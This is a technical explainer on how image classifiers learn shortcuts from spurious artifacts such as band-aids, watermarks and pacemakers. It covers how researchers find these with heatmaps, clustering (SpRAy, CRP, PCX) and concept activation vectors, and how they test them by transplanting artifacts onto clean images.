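# Finding spurious artifacts in images and transplanting them to test classifiers

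## What a spurious artifact is and why ordinary tests miss it

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as benign or malignant. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Developers train a network on images whose classes they already know, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match those classes. This training doesn't restrict which parts of an image the network uses. If many photographs of one class happen to contain the same irrelevant object, the network can score well by detecting that object.

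An artifact is a feature of an image that is unrelated to the task, such as a watermark, a ruler, a timestamp, or a slight shift in brightness from a particular scanner. Researchers can find artifacts in a dataset, outline them with a mask, and paste them onto other images to see whether the classifier's answer changes. Much of this work uses medical images, where a classifier that relies on an artifact can give the right answer at one hospital and miss a cancer at another.

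The standard example comes from skin cancer. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes large collections of close-up photographs of moles and other skin lesions. In one widely used selection, 9,209 of the 19,370 benign images (48 percent) show a colourful band-aid or patch next to the lesion, according to *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). None of the malignant images, a little under 2,300 of them, has one, as Rieger, Singh and colleagues report in *Interpretations are Useful* (2019). A classifier trained on this selection can therefore answer "benign" whenever it detects a band-aid and never be wrong on these images.

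The band-aid is the artifact. The lopsided count is a spurious correlation, a statistical link in the dataset between an artifact and a class that does not hold in the world. If the trained classifier predicts "benign" because of the band-aid, it has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The paper distinguishes the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the rule that a network learns.

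If a ruler appears in a tenth of the benign images and a tenth of the malignant ones, it is still an artifact, but it doesn't correlate with the diagnosis, so detecting it doesn't help a classifier. A network may also not use a correlated artifact, because it found enough evidence elsewhere in the image. Counting band-aids in each class can therefore establish a correlation, but it can't show whether a particular network has learned the shortcut.

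### Why a held-out test rewards the shortcut

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the dataset, train on most of it, and measure accuracy on the rest. The following counts are invented, and more extreme than the real ones, to make the arithmetic easy. The last column represents a clinic where band-aids are equally common beside both kinds of mole.

| | Training set (800) | Random test set (200) | New clinic (200) |
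|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, band-aid | 360 | 90 | 50 |
| Benign, no band-aid | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Malignant, band-aid | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Malignant, no band-aid | 392 | 98 | 50 |
| Correct by the rule "band-aid means benign, otherwise malignant" | 752 (94%) | 188 (94%) | 100 (50%) |
| Correct by a rule that examines the mole and is right 85% of the time | 680 (85%) | 170 (85%) | 170 (85%) |

Shuffling gives the test set the same proportions as the training set, so the shortcut works equally well on both. The band-aid rule scores nine points higher on the test set, so a developer who chooses by test score picks it. At the new clinic, that rule is no better than chance, and it classifies all 50 malignant moles that have a band-aid as benign.

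Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the same thing with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). A small network learned position. It scored well on a random test set but fell to guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes. No test drawn from the same distribution as the training images could have distinguished the three rules. The researchers argue that a bigger dataset doesn't help much either, because large collections also have systematic biases.

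*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) gives a version of the invented table with real measurements. The experimenters sorted photographs of cats and dogs by fur colour and trained one network only on dark cats and light dogs. It scored 93.92 percent on test images with the same pairing but 45.78 percent on light cats and dark dogs, slightly worse than guessing. A network trained on unsorted photographs scored between 89 and 93 percent on every test set, but its 92.52 percent on dark cats and light dogs was lower than the biased network's score.

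These problems are not limited to toy data. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training set, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will generalise. They add that networks tend to prefer simple features over complex ones when both predict the label. A bright patch of uniform colour is a very simple feature, so networks would tend to prefer it when it predicts the label.

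An obvious fix is to score the images with and without band-aids separately and look for a gap, but a gap can appear even when the network hasn't learned the shortcut. Rieger and colleagues made roughly this comparison using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher malignancy score than a randomly chosen benign one. Their network's AUC was 0.93 on the whole test set and 0.87 without the band-aid images. They also trained a network with every band-aid image removed from the training data, so that it had no chance to learn the shortcut, and its AUC fell almost as much, from 0.93 to 0.88.

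So most of that gap has some other source. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) suggests that the patch images, which are consistently at a lower scale, may be easier to classify even for a network that ignores the patch. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks*, however, reports a drastic effect on the same data with a different network. Without patches, that network misclassified benign images as often as it got them right. The two results are compatible, since different networks can learn different rules, but a comparison between groups of images always mixes reliance on the artifact with the difficulty of the images. Separating the two requires changing the artifact and leaving the rest of the image alone. The transplant test does this by pasting the artifact onto clean images, meaning images that do not contain it.

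### Layers, activations and heatmaps

Researchers have to suspect an artifact before they can transplant it, and they mostly use heatmaps to find one. A heatmap scores each pixel by how much it contributed to an output of the network, and researchers display the scores as a picture the same size as the original. If the high scores lie on the band-aid and not on the mole, something is probably wrong.

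The scores come from a neural network, which is a stack of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight set during training, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function (one common choice replaces negative sums with zero). The result is the unit's activation. The lowest layer takes in the pixels. The top layer has one unit per class, and that unit's activation is the score for the class. Units in low layers tend to respond to edges and corners, and units in higher layers to whole objects.

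A network computes a list of activations for an image at every layer. If a layer has $m$ units, the list has $m$ entries and is a point in an $m$-dimensional activation space. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) splits a network into two parts at a chosen layer. The first part turns the image into activations, and the second turns those activations into an answer.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces a heatmap by passing the output score backward through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the units in proportion to their contributions. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) compares this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, since each unit must pass on all the relevance it receives.

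A network with two pixels and two hidden units is small enough to compute by hand. Pixel P lies on the band-aid and pixel M on the mole. Unit A receives 1.5 from P and 0.5 from M, so its activation is 2. Unit B receives 0.25 from P and 0.75 from M, so its activation is 1. The output is the score for "benign", which weights A by 3 and B by 2. A contributes 6 and B contributes 2, so the score is 8.

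Now backwards. A supplied 6 of the 8, so its relevance is 6, and B's is 2. Three quarters of A's activation came from P, so P gets 4.5 of A's 6 and M gets 1.5. A quarter of B's activation came from P, so B's 2 splits into 0.5 for P and 1.5 for M. In total the band-aid pixel has 5 and the mole pixel 3, which again makes 8. Written generally, with $z_{ij}$ for what unit $i$ contributes to unit $j$ in the layer above, the relevance of unit $i$ is

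$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}} R_j .$$

When contributions nearly cancel, the plain rule assigns relevances much larger in magnitude than the score they are meant to explain. For example, contributions of 6 and −5 give an output of 1, but relevances of 6 and −5. Practitioners therefore use variants. Anders and colleagues describe one that increases each positive weight by a multiple $\gamma$ of itself before computing the shares. With $\gamma = 1$, the relevances in this example become about 1.7 and −0.7, which still sum to 1.

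A heatmap shows where in an image a classifier finds its evidence, but not what that evidence is. In the cats-and-dogs experiment, heatmaps from another method (LIME) covered the animal's fur for the biased networks, as expected, but it was unclear how they differed from the heatmap of the unbiased network. Fur colour and the shape of a dog occupy the same pixels. An artifact like a band-aid is much easier to distinguish with a heatmap when it lies away from the mole.

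### The watermark that identified horses

The milder case made the problem famous. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied LRP to two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that does not use a deep network, and the other was a pretrained deep neural network fine-tuned on the same photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses.

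The neural network's heatmap covered the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's covered the lower left corner of the picture, which contained a source tag, the photographer's watermark. About a fifth of the horse images had one, and nobody had noticed in years of use. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's images came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright mark.

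Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse images, which considerably weakened the Fisher vector model's decision. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the model had correctly called a car, its answer changed to "horse". Removing the tag from the horse images left the neural network's decision virtually unchanged. Both classifiers were trained on the same images, in which the tag was correlated with horses, but only the Fisher vector model used it.

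Neural networks can also rely on watermarks. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a similar experiment with VGG16, a widely used network design, on the same benchmark. Its method yields a range of heatmaps for each image, and the watermark still scored high at the 5th percentile, near the bottom of that range. A correlation may become a shortcut in one trained network but not in another, so someone has to check each network.

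The "Clever Hans" in several of these titles was a Berlin horse, famous in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic. In 1907, people discovered that he was reading the questioner's body language. Delzer and Bender complain that research on the problem has split into communities that seldom cite one another and use their own terms, such as "Clever Hans" and "shortcut learning".

### The datasets and their artifacts

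Much of the evidence on masks and transplants comes from four medical datasets. The first three rows below are based on Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, and the last is based on *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023). The right-hand column lists controlled artifacts, which researchers insert themselves.

| Dataset | Images and task | Real artifacts | Controlled artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
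| ISIC2019 | 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, eight types | Band-aid (beside benign moles only), ruler and skin marker (linked to malignant lesions) | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope, in 20% of melanoma images |
| HyperKvasir | 10,662 endoscopy images, disease or no disease | Insertion tube (mainly no disease) | Timestamp in 10% of disease images |
| CheXpert | 28,878 chest X-rays from a larger collection, with or without cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) | Pacemaker (mainly cardiomegaly) | Raised brightness in 10% of cardiomegaly images |
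| Pediatric Bone Age | 12,611 hand X-rays, five age bands | "L" marker | The words "Clever Hans" in 50% of images from the youngest band |

ISIC2019 is a larger selection than the one behind the band-aid counts given earlier.

The "L" is a lead marker that a radiologist lays beside the hand to record which hand it is. Its size matters more than its presence because the images are scaled to make all hands similar in size. The letter therefore appears larger beside a small child's hand, and a network can estimate age from the letter without using the bones.

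Pacemakers are borderline artifacts. People with pacemakers have heart trouble, so the link with an enlarged heart may well hold outside the dataset. A pacemaker still counts as an artifact because the task is to judge the heart from its appearance, and a healthy-sized heart should be classified as healthy-sized even with a pacemaker beside it. Skin markers are similar. The dermatologist who drew on the skin presumably had a reason, but the ink does not make the lesion malignant. Anders and colleagues concede that the line between artifact and legitimate feature often depends on expert knowledge and on what people expect of the model.

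### Why researchers insert artifacts themselves

Nobody has a complete set of labels for real artifacts, because human annotators miss some. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues inspected images that had no label for a ruler or a pacemaker but scored high on a detector for one, and they found rulers and pacemakers. Outlines are rarer than labels because someone has to draw them pixel by pixel. So if a method reports no artifact in an image, or marks an odd region, it can be hard to tell whether the method or the label is wrong.

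When researchers add an artifact themselves, they know which images contain it and, for the timestamp and the circle, which pixels it covers, so they can check an automatic mask against the true one. They also have two versions of each image, identical except for the artifact, and they choose how strongly the artifact correlates with the label. If a timestamp appears in 10 percent of the disease images and in no others, it always indicates disease, but the network still has to learn other features to recognize the remaining 90 percent. Raised brightness affects the whole image, so it stands in for artifacts without a specific location.

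This resembles a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a trigger in the training data to control a model later, but Anders and colleagues distinguish the two. A backdoor attacker puts the trigger on images from other classes and falsifies their labels, so only the trigger predicts the false label. An artifact like the band-aid appears alongside genuine evidence for the class, has a weaker effect on the classifier, and is harder to detect. The controlled artifacts in the table imitate the band-aid pattern, with true labels and a single affected class.

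Inserted artifacts imitate real ones imperfectly. A stamped timestamp varies less in shape, angle and lighting than real rulers do. *Reveal to Revise* gave its inserted text a random size, position and rotation, which helps. Even so, most of the correction methods it tested failed to stop a VGG-16 network from relying on the text, and the paper concluded that the text's signal was too strong. The same methods had made at least some progress against the band-aid artifact.

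## Finding artifacts nobody has named yet

A developer with a new dataset doesn't know which artifacts it contains. Looking at heatmaps one at a time can reveal an artifact, as it did with the horse watermark, but a dataset like ISIC2019 has far too many images for that. Someone who samples a few hundred heatmaps might see a rare artifact once or twice and dismiss it.

Software can first sort the images to find groups on which the classifier behaves unusually, or sort the classifier's units to find some that respond to unusual things. A person then examines a handful of groups and works out what the members of each have in common.

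### Grouping images by their heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in the same paper as the horse watermark. It assumes that a classifier produces similar heatmaps for all the images on which it uses a particular shortcut, and different heatmaps for the rest. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Choose one class and compute an LRP heatmap for each of its images. (With several classes at once, the groups might simply reproduce the classes.)
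2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the remaining steps.
3. Measure how similar each heatmap is to every other. For $n$ images, this gives an $n \times n$ matrix of similarities.
4. Apply spectral clustering, which divides the images into groups with high similarity inside each group and low similarity between groups.
5. Look at the images in each group and decide whether the classifier has a good reason to treat them alike.

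Spectral clustering can also indicate how many groups there are. Let $A$ be the matrix of similarities, with zeros on the diagonal, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of $A$. The method computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

and finds its eigenvalues, the factors by which $L$ stretches certain special vectors. Several eigenvalues near zero, followed by a jump, indicate that number of groups. The jump is the eigengap.

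Suppose a class has four images. Heatmaps 1 and 2 both lie on a watermark, heatmaps 3 and 4 both lie on a horse, and the two heatmaps in each pair have a similarity of 1. Heatmaps from different pairs have a similarity of 0.1. The eigenvalues of $L$ are then 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83, and the biggest jump comes after the second, which correctly indicates two groups. If the similarity between heatmaps from different pairs rises to 0.5, the eigenvalues become 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.5. The biggest jump now comes after the first eigenvalue, so the four heatmaps count as one loose group.

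SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher vector model on the horse photographs. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted wooden hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two highlighted the watermark, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. The watermark probably produced two groups because its position in the heatmap differs between the two formats.

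The aeroplane result is better evidence that SpRAy can find unknown artifacts, because Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the watermark. The neural network that had ignored the watermark accepted only square images, so the software padded the borders of every photograph. Around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. SpRAy found unusually large eigengaps for the aeroplane class, and the network's output changed strongly when the researchers changed the padding method. Inspecting the dataset would not have revealed this artifact, because the padding wasn't in the original photographs.

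Someone still had to read the eigenvalues for each class, which is feasible for 20 classes but not for hundreds. Anders and colleagues automated this with a score for each class. They cluster the class's heatmaps in several ways and measure, for each clustering $C$, how far apart the clusters lie compared with the spread inside them. They call this separability $R(C)$ and average it over the set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings:

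$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C) .$$

The analyst starts with the classes with the highest $\tau$. A high score means only that the heatmaps fall into distinct groups, which could have a cause other than a spurious artifact.

### Why ruler images scatter

Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel works well for an artifact that always appears in the same place, but a ruler can lie anywhere around a mole. Suppose a heatmap has only three regions: the left edge, the top edge and the mole. An image with a ruler on the left has relevance scores of (5, 0, 3), one with a ruler at the top has (0, 5, 3), and a clean image has (0, 0, 3). Cosine similarity, a common measure, runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same proportions) for scores like these. It is 0.26 between the two ruler images, but 0.51 between each ruler image and the clean one. Clustering would therefore place each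 ruler image closer to the clean image than to the other ruler image.

Comparing relevance at an inner layer of the network can avoid this problem. LRP passes relevance back through every layer, so it also scores the units inside the network. In most image networks, these units come in sets that apply the same weights at different positions, so one set might respond to ruler markings wherever they are. Papers in this field usually call the whole set a neuron. If the analyst keeps only each neuron's highest relevance across all positions, location no longer affects the comparison. With one neuron for rulers and one for moles, both ruler images become (5, 3) and the clean image becomes (0, 3). The cosine between the ruler images is now 1, and between either of them and the clean image it is still 0.51.

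In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues observed the same effect on melanoma images from ISIC2019 with ResNet50, a common network design. When they clustered ordinary heatmaps, images with a black circle around the lesion formed a group, but the ruler images were scattered across the map. When they clustered relevance scores from an inner layer, the ruler images also formed a group. This second method also grouped band-aids beside benign moles, as well as skin markers and light reflections in images of benign keratosis, a harmless growth. In the version of the dataset with inserted black circles, it found another cluster with a different type of black circle, presumably one already in the original photographs.

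A cluster of band-aid images could form because the images look alike, not because the classifier uses the band-aid. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues present some evidence against this explanation. They found an isolated cluster of band-aid images, then retrained the network to ignore band-aids. When they ran SpRAy again on the same images, the images no longer formed a cluster.

### Searching among neurons

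The inner-layer scores form a table with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. SpRAy compares the rows, but an analyst can also compare the columns. Two neurons count as similar if their relevance rises and falls over the same images. Software draws the neurons as points on a flat map, with similar neurons close together, and the analyst inspects any that lie apart from the rest. This approach assumes that the network has many redundant neurons, so that the ones for legitimate features cluster and an unusual one stands out.

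Data-Agnostic Representation Analysis (DORA) compares neurons without using a dataset. For each neuron, it generates an artificial image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible, then records how strongly all the other neurons respond to that image. Neurons whose images produce similar responses are close together on the map. This could help a developer who has a network but not the images used to train it. But DORA measures activations, not relevance, so it may flag a neuron that responds to rulers even if that neuron has little effect on the diagnosis.

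Pahde and colleagues tried both methods on the melanoma classifier. Both found outlying neurons for rulers. DORA also found neurons for white hair, and clustering by relevance found neurons for a bluish tint.

Neither map shows what a neuron responds to, so the analyst needs example images. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) selects the images in which a neuron contributed most to the classifier's answer. It then computes a heatmap for that neuron alone, and the display darkens everything the neuron didn't use. For a band-aid neuron, the analyst sees a row of band-aids on a dark background. This is easier to interpret than an ordinary heatmap, which combines all the neurons' contributions. The number of neurons also stays the same as the dataset grows.

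With CRP, Pahde and colleagues found band-aids, rulers and skin markers in a skin-lesion classifier, and the lead "L" marker in the bone-age classifier. SpRAy also found the band-aids but produced no cluster for the "L". The marker's variable position can't easily explain this failure, because SpRAy was already using inner-layer scores in these experiments. Pahde and colleagues don't explain it. Perhaps most X-rays contain an "L" and only its size matters to the network, in which case there may be no separate group of images to find.

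Raised brightness in chest X-rays had the opposite result. The brightened images formed a clear outlying cluster, but no neuron stood out. Even when Pahde and colleagues picked out the neurons that contributed most to this shortcut, the example images did not make the brightness obvious. A slightly brighter X-ray is harder to recognize than an "L" on a dark background because it looks much like any other X-ray.

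### When the artifact is the normal case

These searches mostly look for outliers, on the premise that a shortcut is an exception to how the classifier normally works. That premise fails when the shortcut is sufficiently common. Pahde and colleagues demonstrated this with PTB-XL, a collection of 21,837 electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity through 12 leads. In half of the recordings with left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, they replaced the first second of one lead with a constant high value, which they call static noise.

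The trained network relied on the noise. Its false positive rate for the condition was about zero on normal test recordings and 43 percent when every test recording contained the noise. SpRAy grouped the affected recordings together, but the group was large and looked ordinary, so an analyst who checked only the outliers would have missed it.

Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) don't require the artifact to be unusual. PCX takes the inner-layer relevance scores for one class and fits a Gaussian mixture model to them, which describes the images as several overlapping clouds of points. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, a typical pattern of relevance over the neurons. The analyst sees a few representative images for each prototype and the neurons that matter most to it. This splits the class into the different strategies the classifier uses to recognize it, including the common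 ones.

For the electrocardiograms, one prototype covered 50 percent of the test recordings with the condition, exactly the share that contained the noise. Two neurons that responded to the noise had high relevance for this prototype and also appeared as outliers in the map of neurons. In this case, the outlier premise held for neurons but not for images.

The table shows how Pahde and colleagues fared with seven artifacts. All the results come from inner layers.

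| Artifact | Among images (SpRAy) | Among neurons (relevance pattern) | Prototypes (PCX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler, skin lesions | Outlying cluster | Outlying neurons | Not reported |
| Inserted black circle, skin lesions | Outlying cluster | Large outlying group | One prototype uses it |
| Insertion tube, endoscopy | Cluster, but not an outlier | Group of neurons, but not a clear outlier | One prototype uses it |
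| Inserted timestamp, endoscopy | Outlying cluster | Group of neurons, but not a clear outlier | One prototype uses it |
| Pacemaker, chest X-rays | Outlying cluster | Outlying neurons | No clear prototype |
| Raised brightness, chest X-rays | Outlying cluster | Nothing visible | One prototype appears to use it |
| Static noise, electrocardiograms | Cluster, but not an outlier | Outlying neurons | One prototype uses it |

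PCX also misses some artifacts, because splitting a class into the classifier's strategies doesn't isolate an artifact that contributes to all of them. In the pacemaker row, for example, no prototype was specific to pacemakers, but a neuron that seemed to respond to them had high relevance in every prototype.

Every artifact showed up in at least one method's results, so it makes sense to run several. However, the people reading these maps had inserted some of the artifacts themselves and knew the others from labels or earlier papers. An analyst without that knowledge would see the same cluster of brightened X-rays but might not work out what the images had in common. The aeroplane padding and the "L" marker come closer to a real search, because the researchers seem to have found both unexpectedly.

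### Why an expert has to judge the outliers

An outlier may also be a valid strategy that the classifier rarely needs. If the classifier correctly recognizes a rare type of melanoma by its distinctive pattern, those images will form a small, separate cluster, just as ruler images do. Pahde and colleagues therefore leave it to people who know the field to decide whether an outlier is an artifact.

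Some of the paper's findings need this kind of judgement. One PCX prototype for ordinary moles relied on red skin. The bluish tint might come from a camera or from the lesion itself, and the paper notes elsewhere that a network's representation of lesion colour can be entangled with natural variation in skin tone. A machine-learning engineer could describe the colour from the example images but probably couldn't say whether it was medically meaningful. In one endoscopy classifier, the PCX prototypes differed in clinically valid features and none focused mainly on an artifact, but that doesn't rule out a shortcut.

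Some of the work before that judgement could be automated. Neuhaus and colleagues, whose method Pahde and colleagues review, use principal component analysis to find combinations of neurons, or directions, along which activations vary most. They keep the top 128 directions and rank them by how confidently the network classifies reference images in each direction. People then examine only the most promising directions.

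Large pretrained models could also attach a description to each neuron. A developer could then search for "ruler", or look through the descriptions for anything that doesn't belong in a diagnosis. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so no single description fits. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by rewriting a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Ideally, each feature then stands for one thing. Pahde and colleagues describe both ideas as promising, but they don't test either in their experiments. A label such as "blue" would also leave open whether the feature is medically relevant.

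### Whether people notice what they don't suspect

A more basic doubt is whether explanations help people notice an artifact they have no reason to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on three tasks: estimating age from hand X-rays, assessing arthritis from knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds. They trained networks on images in which one class had a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

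To check whether a network relied on one of these artifacts, the researchers added it to clean images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant on the artifact if more than 85 percent of the images switched to the artifact's class. They counted the network as normal if fewer than 10 percent switched for every artifact and every class.

They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives their results for the hospital tag as ranges over four heatmap methods, which did not include LRP. The "ideal" heatmap marks only the tag.

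| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network on tagged images, against the ideal (high is good) | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Reliant network against normal network, both on clean images (high is bad) | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against the ideal (high is bad) | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

Heatmaps mark the tag when the network uses it and the analyst looks at the right images (first row), but they also tend to mark it when the network ignores it (last row). On the dog photographs, the two kinds of network are hard to tell apart. A bright spot on a band-aid is therefore a reason to test whether the classifier uses the band-aid, but it doesn't establish that it does.

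The middle row represents an analyst who doesn't know about the tag and sees only clean images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give this analyst no warning, but the numbers are less clear. Three of the four methods score between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. Two normal networks might differ as much, though, and a difference wouldn't necessarily make anyone suspect a hospital tag. The clearest failure was the blurred background, which none of the heatmap methods reliably revealed even when the researchers knew it was there.

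The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some received a warning about possible spurious signals. Participants who saw only the classifier's predictions gave the reliant network a median rating of 4. Without a warning, heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation each lowered the median to 3, which is more cautious but not a rejection. The only group with a median below 3 had received the warning and also saw the results of a test for specific concepts chosen in advance. Their median was 2.

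Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. When they applied the same measures to pure random noise instead of real heatmaps, the score for finding a known artifact was 0.965, compared with 1.000 for a perfect heatmap. They propose replacing the human observer with a second classifier, which receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a network that relies on an artifact or from a normal one. The result is easy to interpret because guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent.

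For each artifact, they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal networks on simple computer-generated shapes. They used 70 of each to train the second classifier and the remaining 30 to test it. With heatmaps as input, its accuracy was between 72 and 83 percent on one set of shapes and almost 100 percent on the other. On the second set, its accuracy was nearly as high even when the images contained no artifact and belonged to unrelated classes. People could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

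So, at least for simple shapes, explanations can contain information about an artifact even when the artifact isn't in the image. Developers can't yet use this to find unknown artifacts, because the second classifier learned from 140 networks whose reliance on that particular artifact was already known. The result is also consistent with what Adebayo and colleagues found, since their claim is about what people can detect.

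Neither study tested SpRAy or CRP, which have two advantages over the conditions that Adebayo and colleagues set up. They search the whole training set, where the artifact does appear, and they show the affected images side by side. The aeroplane padding suggests that grouping can help, since the researchers missed the padding in individual heatmaps and noticed it once SpRAy had grouped them. Grouping will probably help less with blur or brightness, because people can miss these changes even when looking at a whole cluster of altered images.

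## Representing an artifact as a direction in the network

A cluster of ruler images gives a developer a few dozen examples, but the dataset probably contains many more. A numerical description of how rulers change the network's activations makes it easier to find the rest, and to identify which pixels a ruler covers, which the developer must know to cut it out. The usual description is an artifact direction, a vector in one layer's activation space that points from images without the artifact towards images with it. The literature calls this a concept activation vector (CAV), where a "concept" is anything a person could name, such as stripes or a beard.

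Networks often represent one artifact across several neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer, so it can capture an artifact that no single neuron represents.

### From labelled images to a bias score

The standard recipe is short:

1. Collect some images that contain the artifact, for example from a SpRAy cluster, and some that don't.
2. Run them through the network up to the chosen layer and record the activations. As they do with relevance scores, Pahde and colleagues keep only each neuron's highest activation across all positions.
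3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. This is a small program apart from the network under study. Like a unit in the network, it computes a weighted sum plus a constant, and it answers "ruler" if the result is positive.
4. Take the list of weights as the artifact direction $\mathbf{h}$.

The bias score of an image $x$ with activations $\mathbf{a}(x)$ is then

$$s = \mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{a}(x) = \sum_i h_i \, a_i(x),$$

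and a high score suggests that the artifact is present.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron A responds to thin lines, so both ruler markings and body hair activate it, while neuron B responds only to hair. A ruler adds 2 to A's activation, and hair adds 3 to the activation of each neuron.

| Image | Activations (A, B) | Score with h = (1, −1) | Score with h = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
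| Hair | (3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Ruler | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Ruler and hair | (5, 3) | 2 | 5 |

With the direction (1, −1), the last image scores 1 × 5 − 1 × 3 = 2. Both ruler images score 2 and the other two score 0, so any threshold between 0 and 2 separates them.

Most researchers use a support vector machine (SVM) as the linear classifier. With labels $t = 1$ for images that have the artifact and $t = -1$ for the $n$ images' remainder, it looks for the weights and the constant $b$ that minimise

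$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - t\,(\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{a}(x) + b)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert .$$

An image adds nothing to the sum if it lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary. The last term penalises large weights, which favours the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. For the four images in the table and a small $\lambda$, the solution is $\mathbf{h} = (1, -1)$ and $b = -1$.

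### Why the best detector points the wrong way

A ruler has no effect on neuron B, but the SVM gives B a weight of −1 because subtracting B from A removes hair's contribution and leaves only the ruler's. Hair is a distractor here, a signal that affects the activations but is unrelated to the artifact.

The direction (1, −1) detects rulers well because it cancels distractors, but it poorly describes how a ruler changes this network's activations. Adding a ruler to an image moves the activations by (2, 0), whereas a step along (1, −1) also lowers the hair neuron's activation.

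Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose an alternative, the Pattern-CAV. They take the idea from brain imaging, where Haufe and colleagues had pointed out in 2014 that the weights of linear classifiers mix signal and distractors. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. The Pattern-CAV comes from the reverse problem, predicting each neuron's activation from the label. The solution is the covariance between activations and labels, divided by the variance $\sigma_t^2$ of the labels:

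$$\mathbf{h} = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2 \, n} \sum_{x} (\mathbf{a}(x) - \bar{\mathbf{a}})(t - \bar{t}) ,$$

where the bars stand for averages over all $n$ images. If the labels are 1 and 0, this is just the average activation of the artifact images minus the average activation of the others. In the example, that is (3.5, 1.5) − (1.5, 1.5) = (2, 0), exactly the effect of a ruler. The hair drops out because it is equally common in both groups.

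The Pattern-CAV scaled to length 1 is (1, 0), which gives the last column of the table. It is a worse detector because the hairy image without a ruler scores 3 and the plain ruler image scores only 2.

Differences in scale between neurons cause another problem for classifier weights. If a neuron that detects rulers produces values a thousand times larger than those of the other neurons, a classifier needs only a tiny weight on it, so the weight vector barely points along the neuron that matters. *Navigating Neural Space* demonstrates this with simulated points and adds that people seldom rescale activations before fitting a CAV. By contrast, the Pattern-CAV's entry for that neuron grows with the neuron's values.

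Researchers can check both versions on real networks by inserting artifacts into images. The true direction for an image is the difference between its activations with and without the artifact. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues compared this with the computed directions in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, which apply the same weights at every position. They tested timestamps on skin images, brightened hand X-rays and the body parts of cartoon birds from the synthetic FunnyBirds dataset. The Pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction in every layer for all three datasets, while the SVM was better at separating images with the artifact from those without it.

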